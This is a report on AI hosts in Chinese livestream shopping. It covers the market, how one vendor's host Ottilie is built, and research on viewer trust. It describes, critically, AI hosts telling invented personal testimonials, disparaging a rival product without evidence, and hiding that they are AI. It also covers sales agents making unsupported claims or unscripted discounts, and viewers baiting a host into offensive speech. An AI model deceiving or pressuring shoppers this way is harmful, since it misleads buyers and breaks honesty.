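# AI hosts in livestream shopping: how they persuade, what they sell, and how they could be regulated and audited

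## Livestream selling and the AI host

Livestream commerce is the sale of goods or services through live video or audio that lets viewers comment and buy during the stream. China is its largest market. In a growing number of Chinese streams, the goods are presented not by a person on camera but by an AI host, a figure whose image, voice or speech comes from software. In Chinese texts, this host is called a virtual anchor or a digital human anchor.

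### One sale, and who takes part in it

A shopper opens an app such as Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, or Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, and enters a "room", the page for one stream. A host holds up a jacket, describes the fabric and names a price while other viewers' comments scroll past. The shopper types in her height and weight and asks which size to take, and the host answers aloud. A coupon valid for a few minutes appears on the screen, and the host counts down and warns that few jackets are left. Countdowns, low-stock warnings and repeated calls to click are order-urging talk, which is speech that presses viewers to buy now. The shopper taps the product link, applies the coupon and pays without leaving the app. If the jacket does not fit, she sends it back.

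Merchants judge a stream mainly by its conversion rate and its gross merchandise value, or GMV. The conversion rate is the share of viewers who buy. GMV is the total price of orders placed, before subtracting cancellations and returns. If 1,000 people watch and 20 of them order a 200-yuan jacket, the conversion rate is 2% and GMV is 4,000 yuan. If eight buyers then return their jackets, the merchant keeps 2,400 yuan, but GMV is still 4,000.

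A livestream sale involves several parties besides the host. The merchant owns the goods. Article 2 of *直播电商监督管理办法* (市场监管总局、国家网信办, 2025), the livestream measures of China's market and internet regulators, defines the other roles. The platform supplies the online premises and matches buyers with sellers. The room operator is the person or company that opens the account and runs the room, and anyone who in practice runs someone else's room has the same duties. Talent agencies provide planning, management, training and technical support. The measures define the host as a natural person, so an AI host is not legally a host, and someone else, first of all the room operator, must answer for what it says.

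The merchant and the room operator are often the same company. *The Streamer Selection Strategy for Live Streaming Sales* (2025), a paper on how brands choose between human and AI hosts, cites a survey in which shops' own streams made up 52% of China's livestream sales in 2024. Agencies matter more where a famous host sells many brands. They also do much of the work viewers don't see, such as choosing products, checking quality and planning what to say. In *Growing AI Use Marks This Year's Double 11 Shopping Gala* (2026), Yaowang Technology, a listed livestream sales company, told Yicai that AI had cut this preparation from seven days to one or two.

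An AI host also involves the vendor that supplies the software and, when the host copies a real person, that person. *数字虚拟人新规解读和对零售行业的主要影响及合规建议*, a guide for retailers by the lawyer 黄, lists performers, online personalities and shop employees among the people whom companies copy.

### How large the market is

Published totals for livestream sales in China differ by a factor of about three. *半年突破万亿元，直播电商打开消费增量* (人民日报 [*People's Daily*], 2026) reports that the National Bureau of Statistics put retail sales through livestreams at just over 1 trillion yuan in the first half of 2026, up 6.5% on the year, which suggests about 2 trillion for a full year. But *China Stiffens Oversight of USD644 Billion Livestream E-Commerce Sector* (Zhang, 2026) reports that a research centre under the market regulator estimated gross merchandise value at more than 4.5 trillion yuan for 2024, nearly a third of all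 online sales. *报告：直播电商行业加速迭代 迈入精细化运营新阶段* (金融界, 2026) cites an industry report with a total above 6 trillion yuan for 2025, up 20%.

Part of the gap comes from what each publisher counts. GMV includes orders that buyers later cancel or return, as well as fake orders that some sellers place to make a livestream look busy. Returns are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because they would have to cancel out about two-thirds of sales by value, which seems too high for a market that also sells food and phones. The publishers probably also count different streams and purchases.

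The research firm NielsenIQ put the 2025 total at about $900 billion, as 刘 (2026) reported in *报告称中国商业创新正在重塑全球零售格局*. This nearly agrees with the estimate of 6 trillion yuan, which is roughly $880 billion at mid-2026 exchange rates.

According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Live-Stream Commerce Surpasses 6 Trillion Yuan* (2026), the 6-trillion-yuan report was jointly published by MeiOne, the Shanghai agency at whose headquarters the country's best-known host, Li Jiaqi, broadcasts. MeiOne therefore has an interest in the figure. The report's 20% growth rate is also well above the 11.3% rise in livestream transactions that 人民日报海外版 (2026), the overseas edition of the *People's Daily*, gave for the same year. The safer figures are the regulator's 4.5 trillion yuan for GMV and the statistics bureau's 6.5% for current growth.

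There seems to be no official count of AI hosts. The trade site ciw.news, in *China's livestream boom just went fully digital*, put the number above 100,000 in 2025 without giving a source. The consultancy 艾媒咨询, in *2025年全球数字人直播电商产业趋势报告* (2025), valued the world market for selling through AI hosts at $49.3 billion in 2024. If that figure is gross merchandise value (GMV) and nearly all of it came from China, AI hosts brought in about one-thirteenth of China's livestream sales, but both assumptions are very uncertain.

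The online retailer JD.com publishes more specific numbers about its own service. China Daily's *E-commerce giants race to power "618"* (2026) reported that six times as many merchants used JD's AI host in the first four hours of the June "618" shopping festival as a year earlier, and that these streams sold more than 70 million yuan of goods. Sales of 4.5 trillion yuan a year across all platforms average about 2 billion every four hours, so the use of AI hosts on JD is growing fast from a small base.

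### Kinds of AI host

Some AI hosts are played by a performer behind the scenes, and software turns the performer's speech and movements into a character on the screen. Despite the name, a person supplied the voice and movements for Kizuna AI, a Japanese video star who appeared in 2016. Other AI hosts run on software alone. In June 2025 Luo Yonghao, a celebrity seller, went on air on Baidu's shopping platform with two AI hosts that used Baidu's language model to talk to each other and to viewers for more than six hours.

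*From Avatars to Algorithms* (2026), a systematic review of 41 studies, covers both AI-driven and human-controlled "virtual streamers", so a finding about them may be based on a character controlled by a quick-witted person.

A host can also be cloned or invented. A cloned host has the face and voice of a real person, with or without that person's permission. Luo's host was a clone. Jisi, a Chinese vendor, said its newest product needs nine minutes of sample footage and two hours of training to make one, according to *真人主播与AI数字人各展所长* (金, 2026), a report from Hangzhou. An invented host represents no real person. Luo Tianyi, a cartoon singer with a synthetic voice, sold goods on Taobao in 2020.

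AI hosts also differ in whether they can respond to viewers. In 2018 Xinhua, the state news agency, showed a purely scripted presenter, a copy of one of its newsreaders that read out whatever text editors typed in. A scripted sales host reads out a product description in the same way and does not respond to viewers' comments. The host that Jisi runs for a clothing brand does respond. The company says the mouth is the hardest part, because each question needs a different reply and the lips have to match it in real time. It also says that a human team is involved in every line and exchange, so a software-driven host is not necessarily unattended.

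金 found this host hard to tell from a person, apart from a line at the bottom of the screen saying that AI had generated the picture. This notice is a visible label, meaning that viewers can see or hear it. Files can also carry an embedded label, a machine-readable mark in their data that viewers do not notice.

These features can occur in any combination. 黄 considers a three-dimensional, interactive copy of a real person, controlled by a human performer, the legally riskiest type. For shoppers, a cloned host that answers on its own is probably more troubling, because it uses a real person's credibility while no performer chooses the words.

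### Why merchants use them

The most obvious reason to use an AI host is cost. JD says that AI hosts cut the cost of running a stream by 80% to 90%, and it made its service free to merchants in December 2025, according to AsiaOne's *China's 'Lipstick King' confronts slower growth, AI disruption in livestream shopping* (2026). Baidu claims a saving of more than 80%. Both companies supply the technology, and neither percentage comes with an hourly cost in yuan, so the figures are better evidence that AI hosts save money than of how much they save.

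Lower hosting costs can make it worthwhile to stream at hours with few orders. If an hour with a human host costs 200 yuan and the merchant earns 20 yuan per order, the merchant needs ten orders to break even. If an AI host cuts the cost by 85%, to 30 yuan, two orders are enough. That difference can decide whether a merchant streams at three in the morning. Human hosts rarely cover such hours. *The Streamer Selection Strategy* cites an industry survey in which nearly 80% of human hosts streamed for between one and twelve hours a day, and half for between three and eight.

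Li Jiaqi, who has more than 100 million followers, told AsiaOne that an AI version of himself could keep viewers company overnight while he sleeps. This idea relies on a parasocial relationship, a viewer's lasting, one-sided sense of knowing a media figure. Parasocial interaction is the feeling, during a single viewing, that the host is talking to you. Merchants can use AI hosts overnight only where the platform allows it, and Douyin has banned fully AI-generated livestreams.

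AI hosts also appeal to merchants because one can run in ten rooms at once, which would otherwise take ten human hosts, and they remove the risk that a popular host will leave and take the audience along. *The Streamer Selection Strategy* reports that the retailer Oriental Selection lost half its market value after its star host, Dong Yuhui, resigned.

Vendors also claim better sales. JD credits its AI hosts with helping to raise conversion rates by 30% in off-peak hours, and Baidu reports average GMV up by 62%. Both figures are hard to interpret without knowing the comparison, since almost any host would look good against a closed room or a looping video. A field experiment, which randomly assigns real customers, products or streams to different conditions, could settle whether AI hosts increase sales. A quasi-experiment, which compares groups before and after a change that nobody assigned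 at random, could also help, but its results would be less certain.

*The Streamer Selection Strategy* models a brand choosing between human and AI hosts and finds that a mixture usually earns the most, unless one type is much cheaper. In the model, AI hosts reach more people but leave them less sure of what they are buying, so buyers return more goods and the brand has to lower its price. The model partly assumes this result, because its human host removes all of a buyer's uncertainty, which no real host does. Still, it is sensible for brands to be wary of using AI hosts to sell goods that are expensive to take back.

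Most of what is known about AI hosts as sellers concerns Chinese shoppers on Chinese apps. Of the 41 studies in *From Avatars to Algorithms*, 37 took place in China, and the others mostly looked at Twitch and YouTube, where virtual performers mainly entertain. 艾媒咨询 names Amazon among the platforms investing in AI hosts but gives no sales figures for it.

### What sets an AI host apart

A human host gets hoarse, and the countdowns stop when the shift ends after some hours. An AI host does not tire, so any limit on how long it can keep selling to the same viewer has to come from the room operator, the platform or a rule.

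An AI host also has no experience of the product. Lu Lin, a host at a Shanghai agency, told AsiaOne that an AI asked about sizes might just reply with M or L, where a person would give a more nuanced answer and build trust. Better software may well close that gap, but it still won't have worn the clothes. The claim "I wore this all winter" is therefore always false from an invented host, though it may be true from a human one. It is harder to judge from a cloned host, because the person it copies may have worn the product or may never have seen it.

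Finally, an operator can set an AI host's behaviour, such as how often it mentions low stock, and copy those settings to a hundred rooms. Operators have less control when a language model writes the replies, because the same question can get different answers. A false claim in a shared script reaches every room that uses it at once, and so does a correction. An inspector can also ask the host the same question fifty times to see how it treats a hesitant buyer, which would be impractical with a human host.

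## How an AI host runs a sales stream

An AI host that answers viewers has to keep talking about the product but stop whenever somebody asks a question. Chen (2026) explains in *Ottilie* how one such system does this, in enough detail to follow a comment from the viewer's keyboard to the host's reply. The host, Ottilie, is a fictional animated woman. ModelsLive developed her for Chinese skincare streams and later put her on air in English on Twitch, a streaming site best known for video games. Chen founded and runs ModelsLive, so the paper is a vendor's account of its own product.

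### From a comment to a spoken reply

Ottilie has two channels that share one voice. The idle channel reads out a prepared pitch for each of the 12 products in the catalogue, then starts again. Each pitch is 180 to 240 Chinese characters long and has an attention-grabbing opening, followed by an explanation, some advice and a close. At an ordinary speaking pace of about 250 characters a minute, the full set takes roughly ten minutes, so in an hour without comments a viewer would hear each pitch about six times. The interactive channel answers comments and can interrupt the pitch.

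Suppose a viewer asks about face creams while Ottilie is pitching a sunscreen. The software first classifies the viewer's intent as inquiry, scepticism, appreciation or antagonism. It then searches the comment for words that match a product in the catalogue. If it finds a face cream, it copies that product's record into the instructions for the language model. The record covers the product's ingredients and what each one does, its texture, the skin types it suits, how to use it, some talking points and a disclaimer. A glossary also gives neutral descriptions of 23 ingredients, to discourage the model from making medical claims.

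The model then writes six candidate replies. A scoring program ranks them and marks down any that drift to the wrong product, mention a product without approval or repeat recent replies. The sales pitch stops while speech software reads the top-ranked reply aloud. After a short pause, the host resumes the sunscreen pitch at the next sentence.

All this took about 1.6 seconds in the laboratory on a powerful data-centre chip. Writing the six candidates took 1.24 seconds, producing the first sentence of speech took 0.21, and the classification, lookup and ranking together took less than 0.14. Chen says replies that take longer than about two seconds disrupt the flow of the stream.

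Every reply has four fields, which the model writes together:

- a spoken line of at most two casual sentences
- a slogan of 8 to 12 Chinese characters for the screen
- a follow-up question that invites viewers to comment
- a call to action, such as claiming a coupon or clicking the product link

The call to action is a required field, so even an answer to a simple question about skin type includes a prompt to buy, which is a mild form of order-urging talk. General models followed the format less consistently. Ottilie filled in all four fields 98.3% of the time, compared with 61.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which often ran the fields together or left out the call to action.

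### Four kinds of viewer, four tactics

Chen fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, a language model that Alibaba makes available for download. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of the wanted behaviour. Each of the 1,475 examples paired a viewer's comment with a model reply. Half of the comments came from public Chinese beauty streams, and GPT-5.2 wrote the other half in a similar style. GPT-5.2 also labelled the intents. An example stayed in the set only if three human checkers all agreed with its label and rated it as very natural.

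Each intent has its own tactic:

| Viewer's intent | Training examples | Tactic | Test replies with no claim outside the catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | 590 | Give authoritative product advice | 89% |
| Scepticism | 297 | Show empathy, then rebut with evidence | 86% |
| Appreciation | 294 | Use the praise to persuade other viewers | 87% |
| Antagonism | 294 | Deflect with humour | 82% |

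Hostile comments produced the most unsupported claims. Chen's explanation is that joking sometimes pulls the model away from the facts in the catalogue.

Three volunteers also scored Ottilie against five general models, which had the same persona and product information in their instructions. On a five-point scale for how well a reply used verified product information, Ottilie got 4.32, and the best general model, xAI's Grok-4.20, got 3.78. 86% of Ottilie's replies contained no product claims from outside the catalogue, compared with 82% for Grok, 74% for GPT-5.5, 55% for Anthropic's Claude-4.6 and 38% for Google's Gemini-3.1. Claude sounded more natural than Ottilie, scoring 4.91 for fluency against 4.62. The volunteers preferred Ottilie's reply to Grok's 77% of the time.

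These results are less impressive than they look. Chen gives no margins of error, so Ottilie's four-point lead over Grok on unsupported claims could be noise. The "tactfulness" score measures whether a reply uses the tactic that Chen assigned to the viewer's intent. Ottilie was trained to do this on hundreds of examples, yet it scored only 4.45, against 4.36 for GPT-5.5.

Removing the product records from Ottilie's instructions lowered the share of its replies free of unsupported claims from 86% to 43%. Removing only the ranking step lowered it to 77%. So the fine-tuned model contains little product information by itself, and a room operator who lets the catalogue go out of date should expect many more false claims.

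The volunteers judged text, and nobody in this test was shopping. Chen acknowledges that the effect on conversion remains unmeasured.

### The boyfriend and the expensive serum

In one of Chen's sample dialogues, a viewer with dry winter skin asks for a face cream. Ottilie recommends Cloud Cream, saying that it is fairly rich and supports the skin barrier. Ottilie then says that it has dry, sensitive skin itself, and that its boyfriend bought it the cream after complaining that its face felt rough when he kissed it. It adds that even their relationship has improved since then.

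Ottilie is an AI, so the story about its skin and boyfriend is invented. The story is still the most persuasive part of the pitch, because it suggests that someone with the viewer's problem tried the cream and was happy with it. Given the same comment, Grok listed suitable ingredients, such as ceramides and glycerin, but named no product. That answer would help a viewer who wanted to compare creams, but it would be of no use to a merchant. Chen presents the personal story as Ottilie's strength, because it makes the recommendation feel like "a friend's advice rather than a sales pitch".

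This seems to conflict with the paper's scoring rules, which fail a reply on correctness if it contains "invented testimonials", as the face-cream reply does. If the volunteers failed such replies, some of Ottilie's unsupported claims come from a tactic that Chen recommends, and better fact-checking against the catalogue would conflict with the sales method. If they passed them, the true rate of unsupported claims is higher than the reported 14%.

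In another dialogue, a viewer objects that a serum is expensive and mentions a similar one for half the price. Ottilie replies that quality matters as well as price. It says a good product works with one purchase, while a bad one may need replacing and can "mess up your skin and waste your money".

The assigned tactic for a sceptical viewer is a specific rebuttal that can be checked against the catalogue, but this reply gives no ingredient, concentration or test result. It also implies that the cheaper serum is bad, though the host has no information about it, so a viewer could easily come away worried about a good product.

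Grok conceded the point, saying that many luxury serums cost much more without giving proportionally better results for basic hydration. Chen calls this honest but counts it as a commercial failure because it "actively undermines the selling objective". The criticism is partly fair, since a good shop assistant might admit that the serum is expensive and then explain what the extra money buys, but Ottilie doesn't explain that either. The volunteers' preference for Ottilie therefore doesn't show that they preferred more informative answers in every case, and a general model that looks like a poor seller in this test may be giving better advice.

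### How often an AI host makes unsupported claims

A host that replies once a minute around the clock gives 1,440 replies a day. If 14% of replies contain a product claim from outside the catalogue, about 200 replies a day would contain one. The 14% comes from an offline test, and the reply rate is an assumption. A host in a quiet room would reply far less often. The estimate leaves out prepared pitches, which a room operator can check before the stream.

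A claim that isn't in the catalogue may still be true, and some of these claims matter much more than others. *Ottilie* scores the correctness of each reply only as pass or fail. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) describes a finer method for shopping assistants, which splits each reply into claims and checks prices and stock levels directly against the shop's data. A second language model labels each claim about a product's qualities as supported, embellished, contradicted or ungrounded. This method would distinguish slightly exaggerating a cream's richness from offering a cream that doesn't exist.

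Other designs may be better at limiting unsupported product claims. In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) tested Javo, a text-based sales assistant, on 100 shopping, travel and service websites from May to September 2026. Javo's unsupported product claims stayed within a safety limit set before the trial.

Tannenbaum also works for the company that sells the product, and staying within a limit does not mean making no such claims.

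Several precautions probably helped. Both assistants in Tannenbaum's trial introduced themselves as AI, had no invented personal details such as dry skin or a love life, and drew on shop data refreshed daily. A filter checked prices, discounts and policy statements before the customer saw them.

Pressure to sell may also make unsupported claims more common. *Sell More, Play Less* (2026), which introduces a test of selling skill for language models, reports that AI sales agents occasionally offered discounts that were not in their scripts, despite explicit instructions to follow the scripts. In an example from *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), a model tuned to win over an audience described a case as silicone, although the product description did not mention it. The untuned model made no claim about the material.

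Some companies keep a person in the loop instead. *Click-to-Ask* (Yu, Zhong et al., 2026) presents an assistant that drafts an answer from the product data when a human host clicks on a viewer's question. A filter cut the average number of prohibited terms in the system's promotional texts from 4.36 to 0.36. Such a filter would probably miss the boyfriend story, because no single word in it is objectionable, but a human host could decide not to tell it. An executive at Qianxun, a Chinese livestream agency, told Yicai in November 2026 that the company uses AI for repetitive, high-volume work and leaves final judgment to its staff.

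### Unattended on Twitch

Ottilie's Twitch stream has no human operator. The product on sale is ModelsLive's own conversational AI, which appears as a character beside the host. Chen did not retrain the model for this stream. New instructions and a description of the software replaced the skincare persona and catalogue, so moving an AI host to a different product, language and country can take little more than new text. Chen says the host stays factually correct about any product because its claims come from the supplied information. The host's 14% failure rate in the offline test, where it also had that information, is a reason to doubt this.

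The stream runs on a single, cheaper chip, and the delay between a viewer's message and the spoken answer is about ten seconds. That is five times Chen's own limit but well below the 40 seconds in the first test broadcast. Shorter replies helped most by cutting the time the model needs for its first sentence from 15.9 to 8.2 seconds. To cover the remaining delay, the host keeps talking while the model works, then reads the viewer's message aloud just before answering. A slow reply is a poor sign that a host is software, since a human host might also finish a thought before turning to the chat.

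On the first night, several viewers tried to trick the host into saying offensive things. Twitch's automatic moderation missed the test messages that Chen replayed, because it judges a message's written meaning and not how it sounds. Chen added filters for incoming messages and everything the host says aloud, and limited each viewer to one reply every 30 seconds. Technical faults can also leave an unattended host silent. During one broadcast the chip ran out of memory, but because replies had a time limit, only one message went unanswered.

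On Twitch, Ottilie never says that it is an AI. It plays an employee whose boss renames products in the middle of the night and threatens to sell Ottilie to the company next door. The model tended to describe itself with words such as "model", "input" and "output", which spoiled the act, so Chen banned these words in the instructions and also blocked them in the output filter. Chen writes that the audience "knows that she is an AI product", but offers no evidence. Some regular viewers surely know, but a new viewer may not, and the filter could make it harder for Ottilie to give a direct answer if that viewer asked whether it was an AI.

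The sales talk is also less obvious than in the Chinese version. Hard-sell phrases sounded like advertising to a Twitch audience, so the host calls the product a colleague instead of naming it. An on-screen panel still shows the product, but a viewer who only listens would hear what sounds like an employee chatting about work.

### A cloned celebrity

The clone of Luo Yonghao that went on air in June 2025 had an advantage over Ottilie because millions of people already knew the man it copied. Baidu built it with a method it calls "script-driven". According to the World Internet Conference (2025), a Beijing-based organisation, the method uses a script to coordinate the host's words, voice and appearance. Other parts of the system handle live interaction and keep the host looking like the same person over a long video.

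According to Baidu figures reported by TechNode, the system drew on a knowledge base of 13,000 items, generated 97,000 words of product descriptions and coordinated more than 8,300 movements by Luo's clone and a second AI host. If "words" means Chinese characters, as it usually does in Chinese counts, the descriptions would average about 270 characters a minute over six hours. That is roughly the pace of nonstop speech, so they could have filled almost the whole broadcast.

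The figures do not separate text written before the stream from text written during it. A journalist who watched the stream reports in Asia News Network's *In China, digital humans show future of livestreaming e-commerce* that the two hosts made eye contact, spoke in unison and engaged with viewers in real time. Two hosts can speak in unison only if the software has fixed the line beforehand, perhaps by just a few seconds. The most likely arrangement is a long generated script with live answers inserted, much like Ottilie's two channels. Baidu Geek Talk's *Design and Architecture of AI Digital Human Live Streaming System* describes how Baidu's streams schedule script and answers in this way.

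Ordinary merchants can make clones too, through Baidu's livestream platform Huiboxing. Baidu (2025) announced in April that a video as short as two minutes was enough. Baidu Tech Salon's *How Baidu’s HuiBosheng AI Live Platform Generates Super‑Human Scripts and Real‑Time Interaction*, which spells the platform's name differently, describes the steps. The merchant picks the products, uploads a five-minute video for the face and a short recording for the voice, and writes a brief for the script. Merchants who don't want a clone can choose from more than 7,800 ready-made figures and 3,200 voices. To handle viewers' questions, the merchant either writes fixed answers in advance or clicks once to let the software answer. Fixed answers are easier to check, but they cover only the questions the merchant thought of.

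The language model that writes the scripts learned from livestream sales talk, then from examples labelled by experts, and then from feedback on which scripts were better. It can imitate a chosen influencer's pace, emotion and storytelling style, so a host could sound like a famous seller without looking like them. Baidu Tech Salon describes the platform in general, but a celebrity stream such as Luo's probably had more preparation.

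Baidu (2025) announced in November that it had launched its AI hosts in Brazil and was considering expanding to the United States and Southeast Asia.

Baidu's platform differs from Ottilie most in how it decides when to push a sale. Ottilie reads its pitches in a fixed order. Baidu Tech Salon describes a controller that uses reinforcement learning, in which software tries different actions and repeats those that earn a reward. The controller uses the number of viewers, their comments and the current product to choose whether to invite comments, push the sale or move to another product. It earns rewards for orders, growth in comments and watch time. If pushing a sale just after a burst of comments brings in more orders, the controller will learn to do that more often without anyone writing that rule. Baidu Tech Salon lists no rewards or penalties for returned goods or false claims.

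## Why viewers trust a host and buy from it

The usual explanation for a host's selling power comes from a 1956 essay by Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl in the journal *Psychiatry*, about radio, film and television performers who seemed to chat with people they could not see. As AURA Lab's *parasocial interaction* notes, the essay drew on observation rather than experiments. Most research on why viewers feel close to a host, human or artificial, still uses its terms.

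### A conversation with one side missing

Horton and Wohl used the term parasocial interaction for a "simulacrum of conversational give and take" (quoted in Hippel, 2003, *Parasoziale Interaktion*). For example, a presenter looks into the camera, asks how your evening is going, pauses, and carries on as if you had answered. Horton and Wohl write that such performers take great pains to create an "illusion of intimacy" (quoted in Reagle's course handout, *Parasocial relationships, ‘stans’, and ‘try guys’*). They call it an illusion because the performer cannot know the viewer in return.

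Researchers now usually distinguish this momentary feeling, called parasocial interaction, from a lasting parasocial relationship. A shopper who laughs when the host teases her about her taste in jackets has had a parasocial interaction, even if she has never seen the host before. If she wonders two days later whether the host has recovered from a cold, she has a parasocial relationship. An invented host can produce a parasocial interaction within a minute, but a relationship takes repeated viewing unless the host is a clone of somebody the viewer already feels she knows.

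Radio hosts sold goods this way before Horton and Wohl wrote. UMKC Special Collections describes Jean King, who from the late 1940s played "Lonesome Gal" on a station in Dayton, Ohio. King called each listener "sweetie" or "dreamboat", told him she loved him better than anybody in the whole world, and sold beer and tobacco to a mostly male audience. When more than 50 other stations picked up the programme, King adapted the scripts to each local market. An operator who copies an AI host into a hundred rooms, each with slightly different text, does much the same thing with less work.

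Schramm's encyclopedia entry *Parasocial Interactions and Relationships* describes parasocial interaction as one-sided because the viewer's reaction cannot reach the performer. An AI host that answers comments fits this description less well, because a viewer's typed question changes what the host says next. The viewer who asked has a real exchange, but any closeness is still one-sided, since the software can look up the right face cream without retaining anything about that viewer. For everyone else, the stream is about as one-sided as a radio broadcast.

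### Twelve statements and a score

Researchers measure these feelings mostly with surveys. *My Favorite Streamer is an LLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 334 fans of Neuro-sama, an AI-driven animated character that chats with viewers on Twitch and the Chinese video site Bilibili. The fans rated 12 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Four were about thinking, such as "I pay close attention to Neuro-sama's behaviors and response patterns." Four were about feeling, such as "Watching Neuro-sama's streams makes me feel relaxed and comfortable." The last four were about wanting to act, such as by asking a question during a stream.

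Cronbach's alpha measures whether people who agree with one statement in a group tend to agree with the others. Researchers usually want at least 0.7. The three groups of statements scored 0.69, 0.71 and 0.76, which is acceptable.

Consistent answers don't prove that the "parasocial interaction" scale measures parasocial interaction, though. Viewers may find a host relaxing in the same way that people find background music relaxing. Some of the statements are also about what fans often do, so the scale partly measures the lasting relationship as well.

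### From feeling addressed to placing an order

Researchers propose that a host leads viewers to buy in roughly the following way. A shopper asks about a cream for her dry skin, and the host answers her aloud. She feels addressed, then somewhat close to the host, and so more willing to believe it. Because she believes it, she orders the cream without reading reviews or comparing prices.

The step about checking less comes from the heuristic-systematic model, a theory of how people process information. *From Attention to Action* (2026) applies it to virtual hosts. Systematic processing means examining details such as the ingredients and the price per gram. Heuristic processing means judging from one or two cues, such as whether the host seems knowledgeable. This shortcut is sensible for a cheap jacket, since an hour of research isn't worth the money it might save. It works less well when the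 seller can change the cue without changing the product. For example, an operator can make an AI host friendlier without improving the cream it sells, while a human host who has been friendly and honest for years has something to lose by recommending a bad one.

Few studies follow viewers' responses to a host through to a purchase. Xu, Dastane and colleagues (2024), in *The future of live-streaming commerce*, surveyed 354 people and found that those who rated AI hosts as more personalised and human-like also reported more parasocial interaction, which was associated with a better image of the brand. They did not examine whether this led to purchases.

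Researchers use mediation analysis to estimate how much of an effect passes through a step such as trust, by multiplying two estimates. Suppose that greeting viewers by name raises trust by 0.5 points on a five-point scale, and that each extra point of trust raises purchase intention by 0.4 points. The effect through trust is then 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 points. If the greeting raises intention by 0.3 points in total, the other 0.1 must come from something other than trust, perhaps because viewers find the greeting funny.

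*How Can AI Virtual Streamers Gain Consumer Trust to Influence Purchase Intention* (2025) applies this method to 410 people who had watched AI hosts sell products. It reports effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers vary. Respondents who rated the host's image (its cuteness and liveliness) one standard deviation higher scored 0.411 standard deviations higher on purchase intention. Trust accounted for 0.096 of that difference, less than a quarter. This figure is the link from image to trust (about 0.31) multiplied by the link from trust to intention (0.305). The remaining 0.315 was direct.

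The host's professionalism and responsiveness mattered much less. Their direct link to intention to buy was 0.055, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and their indirect link through trust added 0.056. This fits poorly with the view that viewers buy because a well-informed host answers their questions. Perhaps most of the AI hosts these people had seen were about equally competent and differed mainly in looks.

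These numbers cannot establish the proposed path, because respondents answered all the questions at one time. Someone who had already bought something may have rated the host as trustworthy because of the purchase. Someone who loves new technology may have given high ratings for cuteness, trust and intention for that reason alone. Neither problem would show up in the calculation. If a researcher swapped trust and intention in the model, the product of the two links would probably still be positive.

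The survey answers may partly reflect general enthusiasm. One common factor accounted for 46.1% of the variation in all the answers. The researchers treat this as safe because it is below a conventional limit of 50%, but it is still a large share for a questionnaire meant to measure several different things.

Randomly assigning viewers to a warm or a cool host solves only part of this problem. Any difference in trust then comes from the host, but the link between trust and buying may still reflect something else about the viewers who ended up trusting. To test that link, a researcher would have to change trust separately, for instance by telling some viewers that the host had misdescribed an earlier product.

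### What people say they would buy

Most studies in this literature use questionnaires. By a count of the table in *From Avatars to Algorithms*, 24 of its 41 studies rely on questionnaires, in a few cases with interviews, 13 include an experiment, two use sales records and two are mathematical models. The paper's text, however, says that most of the studies are experiments. Heavy reliance on questionnaires has also been a problem in research on human hosts. Of the 26 earlier studies listed in *Popularity, face and voice* (Xiong, Yang and Su, 2023), 23 used them.

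Both kinds of study usually measure purchase intention, or how strongly a person agrees with a statement such as "I would buy this product". People can agree without spending any money, and even those who place a real order can cancel it or return the goods. A host that raises purchase intention by half a point might therefore sell many more jackets, or no more than before.

Experiments at least show what changes people's answers. These four sets tested virtual hosts, a category that includes characters controlled by people, and the summaries come from *From Avatars to Algorithms*:

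| What the experiments varied | Participants | Effect on purchase intention |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory language from an AI-backed or human-backed host (Hu and Ma) | 633 in three experiments | Lower for the AI-backed host, higher for the human-backed one |
| Virtual or human host, practical or pleasurable product | 1,068 in four experiments | No difference for practical products; human host better for pleasurable ones |
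| Assertive or gentle message, virtual or human host | 1,119 in three experiments | Assertive worked better for virtual hosts, gentle for human ones |
| How realistic the host looked and behaved | 604 in three experiments | Realistic behaviour helped only when the host looked unrealistic |

The review gives no effect sizes for these experiments. Fewer than a third of its 41 studies reported any, and none showed evidence of registering its plan in advance. The direction of the effects is therefore more reliable than any estimate of their size.

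Participants in Hu and Ma's study seem to have rated an AI-backed host lower for saying that a cream "feels like silk", which implies that somebody has felt it. If so, the skincare host Ottilie's story about its dry skin and its boyfriend should put buyers off, at least those who know that it is an AI. Gong and Sun's five experiments from 2025 partly conflict with this, because emotional language made people more willing to follow a virtual host's advice, though less so when they were shopping for something practical. The two results are compatible if viewers accept an artificial host that sounds excited but not one that claims to have touched the product. No experiment in the review's table tests an invented biography like Ottilie's.

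Another study in the review, with a survey of 411 people and an experiment with 160, found that viewers trusted human hosts mainly for their integrity, while trust in virtual hosts depended on social presence, the sense that somebody is there. If this holds more widely, an operator could win trust by making a virtual host livelier without making it more honest.

### What people actually bought

Sales records avoid a weakness of survey answers, which commit the respondent to nothing. The best evidence that a host's friendly company increases sales comes from "Two Streams to Success", a study of livestreams with human hosts, summarised in UIC Business' *How Live Streaming Drives Online Sales*. Yingda Lu, of the University of Illinois Chicago, and colleagues analysed more than 10,000 products from hundreds of online retailers. They used software to examine the video, motion and speech in the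 streams and to separate streams about the product from those built on chat, entertainment and getting to know the audience.

Retailers that took up livestreaming sold over 40% more on average. Streams about the product helped most when it had few reviews or pictures, perhaps because viewers lacked information. Sociable streams often raised sales more than streams about the product did, particularly for sellers with strong ratings, so a host can sell a lot without saying much about the product. However, the retailers chose whether and how to stream, and those that succeeded with sociable streams may have been better at selling anyway.

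It is unclear how far this extends to AI hosts. A cloned host can draw on the reputation of the person it copies, while an invented host in a new room has none of its own, though its shop may have one. *How AI digital-human livestreaming influences consumers' purchase intentions* (Cao, 2025) is a student thesis on the stream by Luo Yonghao's clone. Cao concludes from interviews and social media posts that trust in Luo transferred smoothly to the clone. Source credibility was the most prominent theme, at 35%, compared with 19% for parasocial interaction. Novelty, at 15%, mattered at first but faded quickly. Interviews are weak evidence of causes, but this ranking is plausible because Luo's viewers already had an opinion of him.

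Xiong and colleagues tried to predict the GMV of 19,175 broadcasts by 75 Taobao sellers between April 2020 and November 2021. Measures of popularity, such as views, predicted it best, as expected, since a larger audience includes more potential buyers. The host's voice predicted sales better than the host's looks, and for male hosts it predicted sales even better than popularity did. A merchant can change an AI host's voice from a menu, but this might not change sales, because the voices associated with high sales may simply belong to experienced sellers.

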